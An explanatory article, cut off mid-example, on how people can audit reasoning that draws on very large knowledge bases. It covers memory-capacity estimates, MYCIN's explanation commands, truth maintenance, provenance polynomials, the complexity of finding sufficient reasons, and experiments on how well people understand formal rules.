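# Auditing machine reasoning that draws on millions of facts: what a person can follow, check and correct

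## What separates a human-sized from a machine-sized knowledge base?

Auditing machine reasoning means following how the machine reached its conclusion, checking the facts and steps it used, and identifying what to correct if something is wrong. This is harder when the reasoning draws on more facts than anyone could read. Some AI systems store their facts as a list of explicit statements. Others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, hold what they have learned in billions of numerical parameters, with no list of statements to read. Either way, responsibility for judging what the system does remains with a person or group, which writers on AI safety call the overseer.

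### A small example

Consider a program that decides whether a drug is safe for a patient. It consults a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules. A fact is a single statement, and three of them matter here: Mrs Lund takes warfarin; warfarin is an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting); ibuprofen is an NSAID (a common class of painkiller). A rule tells the program what follows from what. Two rules matter:

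- If a patient takes a drug, and that drug is an anticoagulant, then the patient has a raised risk of bleeding.
- If a patient has a raised risk of bleeding, and a proposed drug is an NSAID, then the proposed drug is unsafe for that patient.

A doctor asks whether ibuprofen is safe for Mrs Lund. The program combines the two warfarin facts with the bleeding rule and infers that she has a raised risk of bleeding. It then combines that result with the fact about ibuprofen and the NSAID rule, and infers that ibuprofen is unsafe for her. Each inference is a step, and the facts, rules and earlier results used in it are its premises. The two steps form a reasoning chain. The three facts and two rules that the final conclusion depends on are its support set.

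Auditing this verdict involves three jobs of differing difficulty. A nurse can follow the chain of reasoning in less than a minute. The nurse can also check from the page that each step obeys the rules, but not that the premises are true. For example, Mrs Lund may have stopped taking warfarin in March without anyone updating her record. Correcting that error would mean removing the outdated entry and finding every other conclusion that relied on it, including some the nurse has never seen.

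A verdict of "safe" would have been harder to audit than a verdict of "unsafe", because programs of this kind often treat a drug as safe unless they find a reason against it. The conclusion of such a default rule depends partly on what the store does not contain. The nurse could read every line of the chain and approve it even though the record lacked the one fact that would overturn it.

### How much people, databases and language models hold

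The best-known estimate of how much one person remembers is about a billion bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, reached it in several ways, and Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the main one. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material and divided the difference by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that rate gives somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, roughly the capacity of a small memory stick from the early 2000s.

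Landauer's figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that his other methods gave results in the same range, and that he replied to a detailed critique of his work. Their own estimate of 12.5 million bits covers only what an adult knows about the English language, nearly all of it word meanings. That is about one per cent of Landauer's total, which seems plausible.

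The usual example of a machine-sized explicit knowledge base is Wikidata, the free database that volunteers and bots maintain alongside Wikipedia. It records statements such as "Marie Curie, occupation, physicist". *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) reports 1,624,567,397 statements as of 1 January 2025, about a fifth of them with a qualifier, such as the date at which a population figure was true. Even when every fact is written down, the total depends on the unit counted. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) lists 8.08 billion triples (subject, property, value) for a simplified copy of the database. This figure is higher partly because names and descriptions in each language also count as triples.

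A language model has no separate entries to count, so researchers measure its capacity in bits. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic facts, which let them calculate exactly how much information the training data contained. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Storing each parameter as a 4-bit number to save space reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

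Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured something slightly different. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has memorised it. They then enlarged the training set until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that used random labels instead of random strings and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number clearly depends on the set-up, and neither random strings nor random labels are facts about the world, so these results probably support no more than a rough estimate of one to four bits per parameter.

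Even at two bits per parameter, the low end, a model with 500 million parameters would match Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for human memory, and that is a very small model by current standards. The comparison is loose because Landauer's bits include half-remembered pictures and tunes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing all of Wikidata would take a model with around a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

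### What reading everything would cost

Suppose an auditor spends one minute on each fact, enough to read it and glance at its source. Ten million facts would take ten million minutes, or about 167,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 83 person-years. One auditor working for forty years would check 4.8 million facts, less than half of the total.

Checking Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements at one minute each would take some 13,500 person-years, and editors would keep changing the contents throughout. Even the entries that software has already flagged are too many for a small team to check. *WiCleanData* (2026) reports about 6 million violations of type constraints, where a value is the wrong kind of thing for its property, such as a person in a slot meant for a place. Checking these at the same pace would take 50 person-years.

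Published reading times for large texts tend to understate how long a person would need. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center put English Wikipedia at over 5 billion words and said that one person would need about 38 years to read it. That works out to roughly 250 words a minute, 24 hours a day. At the same speed, someone who read for 2,000 hours a year, about the hours of a full-time job, would need about 167 years.

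These sums suggest that, for an audit, a knowledge base is human-sized if its overseers can read all of it before the decision is due or the contents change. The threshold depends on staff and deadlines. Eighty-three auditors could read ten million facts in a year, but a hospital could not wait that long for an answer about ibuprofen. The threshold has little to do with how much a person can remember. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer's estimates put a remembered item at 10 to 14 bits, so a billion bits would be roughly 70 to 100 million items. People pick those up over a lifetime without setting time aside, but an auditor has to read each fact deliberately.

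### Four things that "size" can mean

However, a person rarely needs to read everything. "Size" can mean any of four quantities: the number of facts in the store, the number of facts and rules in the support set, the number of steps in the chain, and the number of premises in each step. The ibuprofen verdict has a support set of five and a chain of two steps, with three premises in each. Those three numbers stay the same whether the store holds fifty facts or ten million.

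A little arithmetic shows why. Take a chain of *n* steps with *k* premises each, which makes *nk* places for premises. All the steps except the last produce intermediate conclusions, *n* − 1 of them, and each must fill at least one of those places, since otherwise the step that produced it did no work. That leaves at most

*nk* − (*n* − 1) = *n*(*k* − 1) + 1

places for items from the store. For the ibuprofen verdict this gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should. The size of the store appears nowhere in the formula. A system may have to search a great deal to find a short chain in a huge store, but the auditor does not have to repeat the search in order to read the result.

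Data about scholarly articles and their citations makes up over half of Wikidata's triples, according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026). The database software behind Wikidata's query service could no longer handle all the data, so the Wikimedia Foundation moved the scholarly data to a separate service. Most users never queried that data. The split damaged a project of the Wikidata contributor Bluerasberry, whose critical account, *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (2026), still predicts that most users will not notice the change.

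The formula also works in the other direction. If a conclusion really does depend on a million facts, and each step takes three premises, the chain needs about half a million steps. The only way to shorten it is to widen the steps. Three questions to the same drug program, with a store of ten million facts each time, show how far the quantities can come apart:

| Question | Support set | Steps | Premises per step |
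|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen unsafe for Mrs Lund? | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| How often did a million past patients on this drug bleed? | about 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| What will the level of the drug in her blood be, hour by hour, for a year? | 4 | 8,760 | 4 |

The bleeding rate comes from a single count that is easy to understand but too large to check by eye. The forecast of blood levels needs only a starting level, a dosing schedule, an elimination rate and a formula that calculates each hour's level from the previous one. A pharmacist could verify all four in a morning but would still have 8,760 small calculations to check. Long chains and wide steps are therefore hard to audit in different ways. Wide steps are awkward even at modest sizes because people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

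A large store still matters when the chain is short, because the auditor has probably never seen the five items before and has to trust the system to report the right five. A default rule makes this worse, since a verdict of "safe" is reliable only if the search for exceptions covers everything relevant in the store.

### Does transparency survive a change of scale?

In the AI safety literature, this problem goes back at least to 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The paper begins with what he called a common view. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting it from the inside as well allows further kinds of verification. Logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, because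 each statement has a precise meaning and is, in a phrase he quoted from Galliers (1988), "open to examination". A neural network's behaviour is spread across numerical weights that mean little to an observer, but the methods that were hard to inspect also tended to perform better.

Muehlhauser then questioned his own summary. A logical system with 200 rules might well be more transparent than a Bayes net (a statistical model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He pointed out that a user can at least query the Bayes net for the probability of a claim, whereas a logical system does not necessarily offer an equivalent. His example may overstate the Bayes net's advantage, since exact calculation in a large one can be impractically slow. His doubt about logic still stands, and it already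 mattered in practice because logical knowledge bases with far more than 200 rules, such as Cyc, existed by then.

At a minute per rule, his two numbers, 200 and 100,000 rules, would take an afternoon and about ten months to read. The larger task is tedious but possible, so reading time alone does not refute the common view. But two rules that are each sensible can produce a bad result together, and 200 rules form 19,900 pairs while 100,000 form about 5 billion. At a minute per pair, checking them all would take two months in the small system and more than 40,000 person-years in the large one. Most pairs are unrelated, and software could pick out the ones that interact. The overseer would then be relying on that software, which bears on another question in the MIRI post, namely how much of a system's transparency belongs to the system and how much to the tools people use to inspect it.

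Part of the difficulty is that the post uses "transparency" for several things at once. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level procedure that a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. She argues that each can exist without the others.

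In the drug program, functional transparency means knowing that the program applies rules to facts to reach a verdict. Structural transparency would include knowing how the code recognises a brand name as ibuprofen. Faults in the code can go unnoticed for years, even in software that experts use daily. Creel describes two standard cosmology packages that implement the same model. Comparing their outputs exposed coding errors that the field had missed. Run transparency includes knowing what Mrs Lund's record contained when the doctor asked. Finding the outdated warfarin entry requires this kind of transparency, because inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. Creel's own example is the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. If the scores are based on arrest records that reflect racial bias, inspecting the algorithm will not uncover the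 problem, and someone has to examine the data and how it was collected.

Creel also rejects the philosopher Paul Humphreys's suggestion that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine every step. Creel replies that examining a long enough program could take longer than a human life. Tracing one input through to one output would not make the whole system transparent either. A program might have a single path that anyone can follow, leading straight to an error message, and be baffling everywhere else.

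A reasoning chain with its support set is one such path. It provides much of the run transparency for a single verdict, which may be all a doctor needs while seeing Mrs Lund. A hospital deciding whether to install the program has to consider future verdicts, and those could use any of the ten million facts.

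## How does a reasoning system record why it reached a conclusion?

A hospital can later audit the drug program's conclusion about Mrs Lund only if the program recorded how it reached that conclusion. For a program that applies rules to facts, the simplest record is a log. Each time a rule produces a conclusion, the program notes the rule and the premises it used. An auditor can use the log to reconstruct one chain of reasoning, but the log does not show whether the same conclusion would also follow from other facts, or what else would change if somebody removed a fact. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed fuller records that show both.

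### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Stanford researchers built the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about its identity, and the premises of those rules became new goals. It settled each goal by trying more rules or asking the doctor.

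*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" that MYCIN built during a consultation. Each node is a goal. It records the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, including which rules succeeded and which premise caused each failure. Two commands let the doctor move around the tree.

In one sample consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN goes up one level in its chain of reasoning and prints the rule that needs the answer. Three of the rule's premises already hold: the organism's response to a standard stain, its rod shape, and its ability to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae,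 a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY goes up another level and shows that MYCIN needs the family to identify the organism.

The HOW command moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, the answer is another rule. For the stain, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor answered. The chain ends there, at a premise the doctor supplied and can check.

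MYCIN's explanations took little work to produce because its rules were built from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template, so a new rule needed no separate explanatory text. The doctor saw a translation of the rule that MYCIN had run, which made the explanation less likely to be a plausible story unrelated to the computation. However, the explanation routines could not read the code that ran the rules. Programmers wrote their knowledge of that code into the routines by hand, so a later change to the code could have made the explanations wrong. Cyc, a much larger knowledge base, also explains answers by displaying the facts and rules behind them.

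### Reasons that the rules left out

MYCIN could show which rules it had applied, but not why those rules were right. This became a problem when researchers built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from the same rules, as Clancey describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, which people regard as undesirable. MYCIN's knowledge base contained none of these reasons.

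The omission matters to an auditor as well as a student. A doctor treating a seven-year-old whose infection resists every other drug needs to know that the harm is stained teeth, because the drug may still be worth giving. The rule also didn't show how firm the age limit was. Looking back ten years later, Clancey (1993) quoted the limit as seven in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*.

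Some of the missing knowledge was implicit in the order of a rule's premises. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask about a child's drinking. The assumption that children are not alcoholics was not stated anywhere for someone to challenge. The knowledge base also did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Writing down all the reasons behind MYCIN's rules would have been hard. According to Clancey, physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them. Explanations also have no natural place to stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a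 pattern they already know. He wrote a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. Most rules gave evidence for only one of those steps, and the reader had to supply the rest.

Clancey had thought of such a justification as an objective statement of why a rule was correct, but by 1993 he preferred a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version of the model and how people were using it. A design rationale would probably help an auditor more, since the auditor could use it to judge whether a rule still serves its purpose. In either form, the people who write the rules have to supply the information, because logging the program as it runs can't recover it.

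### Storing each belief with its grounds

Correcting an error also means finding everything that relied on the incorrect fact. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store the links needed to do this. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's design before proposing an alternative. In Doyle's design, a problem solver draws inferences and passes each one to the truth maintenance system. The system stores each inference as a justification and tracks which statements to believe, labelling those "in" and the rest "out".

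A justification is valid when every statement on its first list is in and every statement on its second list is out. A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification. The links run both ways, so if someone withdraws the entry that Mrs Lund takes warfarin, the system can follow them forward to her raised risk of bleeding and then to the verdict on ibuprofen. Each of these conclusions goes out unless it has another valid justification. The system also forbids circular support. If the record lists her as high-risk because she attends a bleeding clinic, and as a clinic patient because she is high-risk, neither entry can keep the other in. The system keeps the justifications, so it does not have to repeat its work if she starts taking warfarin again.

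De Kleer objected that this kind of system can work with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If the evidence supports two diagnoses equally well, the system selects one, which makes it very difficult to compare the two. An auditor would see a properly justified diagnosis and might never learn of the other.

His alternative gives each conclusion a label, which lists the minimal sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. Take a conclusion that follows from facts *a*, *b* and *c* together, or from *a* and *d*. Its label is

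{*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}.

The system can check whether the conclusion holds in a given situation without repeating the reasoning. It looks at whether the facts assumed there include all of *a*, *b* and *c*, or both *a* and *d*. De Kleer requires that every set in the label be consistent and sufficient for the conclusion, that no set contain another, and that the label include every alternative.

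Labels also limit the damage from contradictions, which any store of millions of facts is likely to contain. In classical logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose one record implies that a patient is twelve and another that she is a retired teacher. De Kleer's system marks the two records as incompatible and removes that combination from every label. Conclusions that need both records lose their support, but those that need only one keep it. An auditor can see which conclusions depend on each record before deciding which record is wrong.

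The drawback is that *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, so thirty assumptions give more than a billion. Most of these sets never appear in a label, but the labels may still grow long.

### Finding every minimal justification

The same idea is important for ontology languages such as OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which people write definitions and general statements such as "every NSAID is a painkiller". A program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. In this field, a justification is a minimal set of statements that is enough for a conclusion, so the conclusion no longer follows from the set if any one statement is removed. Such a set may be short and still hard to understand, but it shows an editor which statements to check.

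One way to find a justification is by deletion. Start with a set of statements from which the conclusion follows. Take out one statement and ask the reasoner whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, leave the statement out, and otherwise put it back. After one pass, the remaining set is minimal. With the example above, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take out *a*. The conclusion fails, so put *a* back.
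2. Take out *b*. The conclusion still follows from *a* and *d*, so leave *b* out.
3. Take out *c*. The conclusion still follows, so leave *c* out.
4. Take out *d*. The conclusion fails, so put *d* back.

The result is {*a*, *d*}. If the procedure had started with *d*, it would have returned {*a*, *b*, *c*}. In a store of ten million statements, the procedure would need to call the reasoner ten million times. Practical tools therefore first collect a smaller set that is enough for the conclusion, for instance by starting with statements that share terms with the conclusion, and prune only that set.

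Someone who wants to remove a false conclusion needs all the justifications, because deleting *d* alone leaves the conclusion in place. Any other justification must lack at least one member of the first, so the program removes *a* from the full store, searches again and finds no justification. It then restores *a*, removes *d* and finds {*a*, *b*, *c*}. It continues until it has tried all the deletions that could reveal another justification.

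The number of justifications for a conclusion can grow exponentially with the number of conditions it requires. Suppose a conclusion requires twenty conditions and each condition follows from either of two facts. There are only 40 facts, but two choices for each condition give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 justifications. An auditor who read one per minute would need almost nine working years. Correcting the conclusion may still be simple, since removing both facts behind any one condition overturns it.

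### Provenance polynomials

Database researchers use the word provenance for a record of where a query's result came from. In 2007 Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings*, showed that several existing kinds of record are special cases of one algebraic method. Each fact gets a symbol. When a derivation uses facts together, the system multiplies their symbols, and when there is more than one derivation, it adds them. The conclusion in the running example has provenance

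*abc* + *ad*.

Replacing a fact's symbol with zero shows what happens to the conclusion when someone removes that fact. Removing *a* gives 0·*bc* + 0·*d* = 0, so the conclusion is lost. Removing only *d* gives *abc* + *a*·0 = *abc*, so the conclusion survives on its other derivation. Writing the polynomial as *a*(*bc* + *d*) shows that every derivation uses *a*, so *a* is the fact to check first.

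The substitution works only if it gives the same result as deleting the facts and running the query again. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) calls this the deletion property and proves it for one definition of provenance in Datalog, a rule language in which a rule can use its own conclusions as input. Such rules complicate the algebra because a derivation can repeat a loop any number of times. Green and colleagues allow for this by extending polynomials to infinite sums.

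A polynomial can hold more information than one of de Kleer's labels. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, give the example 2*r*² + *rs*, which describes three derivations. Two use the fact *r* twice, and the third uses *r* and *s* once each. A label would contain only {*r*}, because *r* is sufficient without *s*. *PUG* (2018) presents a system for tracing database answers that also supports a simpler record called lineage, which tracks only which inputs an output depends on. For the running example, lineage would list *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, so the auditor could not tell that *a* is essential and *d* is not.

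The symbols can take values other than zero. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) lists trust, cost and security among the uses of a stored polynomial. Suppose cost is measured in time, and an auditor needs 5 minutes to verify *a*, 10 for *b*, 1 for *c* and 20 for *d*. Adding the times within each derivation gives 16 minutes for *abc* and 25 for *ad*, so checking *abc* is the quicker way to confirm the conclusion, even though it uses more facts.

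The algebra also helps with the million justifications. If *x* and *y* stand for the two facts behind each condition, the provenance is

(*x*₁ + *y*₁)(*x*₂ + *y*₂) … (*x*₂₀ + *y*₂₀).

A person can read this factored polynomial in a minute or two. It becomes unmanageable only when it is multiplied out. Not every polynomial has such a compact form, but part of the exponential growth comes from listing every term separately.

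### When a conclusion depends on an absence

Doyle's system can also represent a default rule such as "safe unless an interaction is recorded", because the second list in a justification names statements that must be out. The second list for "ibuprofen is safe for Mr Berg" might need only one entry, "ibuprofen interacts with something Mr Berg takes".

This support set is very small, but it stands in for a search across the whole store, because the entry is out only if every attempt to derive it failed. If 400 rules could have produced an interaction, the evidence for its absence includes at least one failed premise for each rule. A rule that can match the store in many ways needs a failure for each of them. Some premises will have failed because the fact is false, and others because nobody entered it.

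Default rules also change the effect of a correction. With *abc* + *ad*, removing facts can destroy a conclusion but never create one. But when someone removes Mrs Lund's warfarin entry, the verdict "unsafe" disappears and the default rule then produces "safe". If the entry was correct and the editor removed it by mistake, the program now reports "safe" even though its earlier warning was justified.

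In databases, the corresponding operation is difference, which returns the rows of one table that have no match in another. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) explores ways to extend the polynomials to this operation. It examines whether any definition of provenance would treat as equivalent all the pairs of queries that ought to be, and concludes that a single definition suitable for every purpose is unlikely to exist. An auditor who writes the same query in two ways might therefore get the same answer with different explanations.

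Systems can still record useful information about absences. PUG handles "why-not" questions, which ask why an answer is missing from a result. MYCIN did this on a small scale. When a user asked whether it had considered steroids, it named a rule that could have used them and the premise that had failed. Such answers work best when the user already suspects what is missing. An alternative is to record a check as a fact, for example that a pharmacist compared Mr Berg's full drug list with the interaction table on 3 June. The pharmacist may have made a mistake, but an auditor has a person, a date and a list to check.

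### When support is spread over many weak facts

A support set can also be large because each fact contributes very little. Probabilities are easiest to combine as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds correspond to zero, and independent pieces of evidence simply add. If each fact adds 0.005, then after *n* facts the probability is

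*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.005*n*)).

Each fact adds 0.005 to the log-odds, so one fact moves the probability from 50% to about 50.1%. A thousand facts bring the log-odds to 5, which is a probability of 99.3%. Reaching 95% takes 589 facts, because it requires log-odds of ln 19, or about 2.944.

Any 589 of the thousand facts are enough to reach 95%, so the number of minimal sets has 293 digits. Removing any one fact from the full thousand lowers the probability by about 0.003 percentage points. No fact is essential and no small group is sufficient, so a list of the most important premises is almost useless. The assumption that the facts are independent matters far more. If the thousand entries are copies of ten reports, the real evidence adds up to 0.05 and the probability is 51%. Someone who checked every entry against its source might find no mistakes and still miss the duplication.

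A Bayesian network, the "Bayes net" in Muehlhauser's comparison, represents quantities as nodes and has arrows only between those that depend directly on each other, which makes its assumptions about independence explicit. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the drug example, arrows might run from warfarin use, age and kidney function to the risk of bleeding.

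The support set has a less definite boundary in a network than in a set of logical rules. In logic without default rules, once five premises prove a conclusion, no additional fact can undo the proof. In a network, any further evidence connected to the question may raise or lower the probability of the answer. The arrows do let the auditor ignore some of this evidence. If kidney disease affects bleeding only through kidney function, the disease has no further bearing once someone has measured that function. Logical rules alone cannot express that a premise makes a conclusion slightly more likely, so MYCIN's designers attached certainty numbers to theirs. Clancey found that these numbers mixed probability with a judgement of how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, and a reader could not separate the two.

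*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks so that people can challenge decisions based on language models. A language model would read an applicant's documents and suggest values for a network's variables, such as income, residency and employment status in a benefits claim. The network would then calculate the result and flag any values that did not fit together. Because experts specify the network in advance, an applicant could object to a particular variable or dependency, and the record would show how each variable contributed to the result.

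The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli describes the translation from language to variables as its most uncertain component. A misread income consistent with everything else would go unnoticed. The tables also grow quickly, since a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows and one with twenty needs more than a million. An auditor can inspect any row, but as with the tetracycline rule, the reason for a probability of 0.3 usually lies outside the table. And if a verdict is based on a thousand equally weak facts, an accurate record of their contributions is a list of a thousand equal numbers.

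### The cost of finding a smallest reason

An auditor would usually want the smallest set of facts that guarantees a verdict. Barceló and colleagues, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), proved how hard it is to find such a set for three kinds of model. Each model takes yes-or-no features of a case, such as whether the patient is over 65, and returns a yes-or-no decision. A sufficient reason is a set of the case's features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. These features describe the case being decided and are different from the facts that a neural network learned in training.

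| Model | Finding a smallest sufficient reason | Checking a proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

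The result for decision trees is surprising because people often recommend them as models that anyone can read. A tree checks one fact at a time, and the facts checked along the path to a decision are always a sufficient reason for it, though they may not be the smallest one. Suppose a tree checks first whether the patient is over 65 and then, on both branches, whether the patient takes warfarin. It classifies every patient on warfarin as "unsafe", while for the others the result depends on age. The path for a 70-year-old on warfarin includes both facts, but taking warfarin is sufficient by itself. In a large tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason may require an enormous search.

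However, an auditor may not need the smallest reason. Checking a proposed reason is fast for a tree, so a program can start with the whole path and apply the deletion procedure described above for ontologies. This quickly produces a reason from which nothing more can be deleted, although a smaller one may exist.

Even that shortcut is unreliable for a neural network, because each check is a hard problem. To confirm that three features guarantee a decision, a program has to show that no combination of the others would change it, and fifty other features have about a quadrillion combinations. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that statements such as "the drug would be unsafe even if the patient were younger" are also easier to compute for linear models and decision trees than for neural networks. All these theorems concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse.

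They also measure how long a computer needs to find the answer, but not how long a person would need to read it. Linear models need the least computer time of those in the table, because a program can rank the features by importance and take them from the top until they guarantee the decision. The thousand weak facts form a linear model. If each could have subtracted 0.005 instead of adding it, guaranteeing a probability above 95% takes 795 of them. A laptop would find those facts in well under a second, but the auditor would have to check them all.

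## Does writing knowledge in logic make it understandable to people?

The theorems about sufficient reasons measure a computer's work, and only experiments can show how much people understand from reading the result. A formal representation is knowledge written in a language with exact rules of meaning and inference. A reader who knows what each symbol means may still not see what a set of statements allows or rules out, which an auditor needs to know. Many researchers nevertheless assume that people can read formal representations because every symbol has a definite meaning.

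Researchers have seldom tested whether people can understand knowledge written in logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. None reported an experiment in which people other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

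### Checking the rules for a robot

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification, a set of constraints on how the blue team could move. They chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game for blue; no plan could satisfy it; or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases, after instructions and practice questions with feedback.

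The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would average 10. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 15, slightly more than the average participant.

Most answers about valid specifications were right, but most were wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Missing a possible loss is the more dangerous mistake for an auditor, because it means approving a faulty system. People who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

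Unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain the low scores. Participants saw the raw formula in some cases, an indented English translation in others and a decision tree in the rest. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats.

The task was demanding because it asked about every possible plan. It was more like a hospital deciding whether to install the drug program than a nurse checking one verdict. Judging a single case seems easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had some training in a similar logic and judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, but they also had only two answers to choose from. In another study that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a formal specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical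 implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

### Length and new concepts

Two related experiments measured what makes rules slow to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and analysed the 452 who met their criteria, mainly passing a set of practice questions. Participants read rules about an alien's taste in food or its medical treatment, so they could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that the alien wants vegetables when it is sad, and another that it is sad on rainy weekends. Participants were then given some observations and a recommended meal or drug, and judged whether the recommendation fitted the rules.

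In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people, analysed responses from 367 and added two tasks. In one, participants predicted the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one observation would make a correct recommendation wrong, or a wrong one correct. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for food and then for medicine.

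| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8, +3.3 | +1.0, +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4, +4.6 | +5.9, +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −15.3, −11.8 | −7.9, −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4, +2.1 | +0.9, +1.9 |

A new concept is a condition that the rules define and reuse, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news". Each new concept slowed people down more than an extra line did, and people were faster when the rules spelled out the whole condition wherever it occurred. Both teams had expected named concepts to save time, because a name keeps the other lines short. Repeating a condition had a small effect that was mostly not statistically significant.

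The rules' complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed people down instead. The type of question affected accuracy more. In five of the six experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took longest over questions about a changed observation, and they also got more of these wrong than questions that asked them to predict a recommendation. Correcting a knowledge base involves the same kind of question, since the editor has to work out what else would change.

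These results come from people who could already use such rules, because both teams excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Many of the people excluded were probably rushing to collect their payment. The rule sets were also short, and those used to test the effect of length had at most ten lines.

### Short justifications that are hard to follow

Even a few lines can be difficult. Horridge and colleagues studied this problem in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), using the minimal sets of statements that ontology tools report as reasons for a conclusion. The following example is of a kind they discuss, rewritten for the drug program:

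1. Anything whose recorded interactions are all mild is a low-risk drug.
2. Every low-risk drug is a drug.
3. Only drugs have recorded interactions.
4. No patient is a drug.

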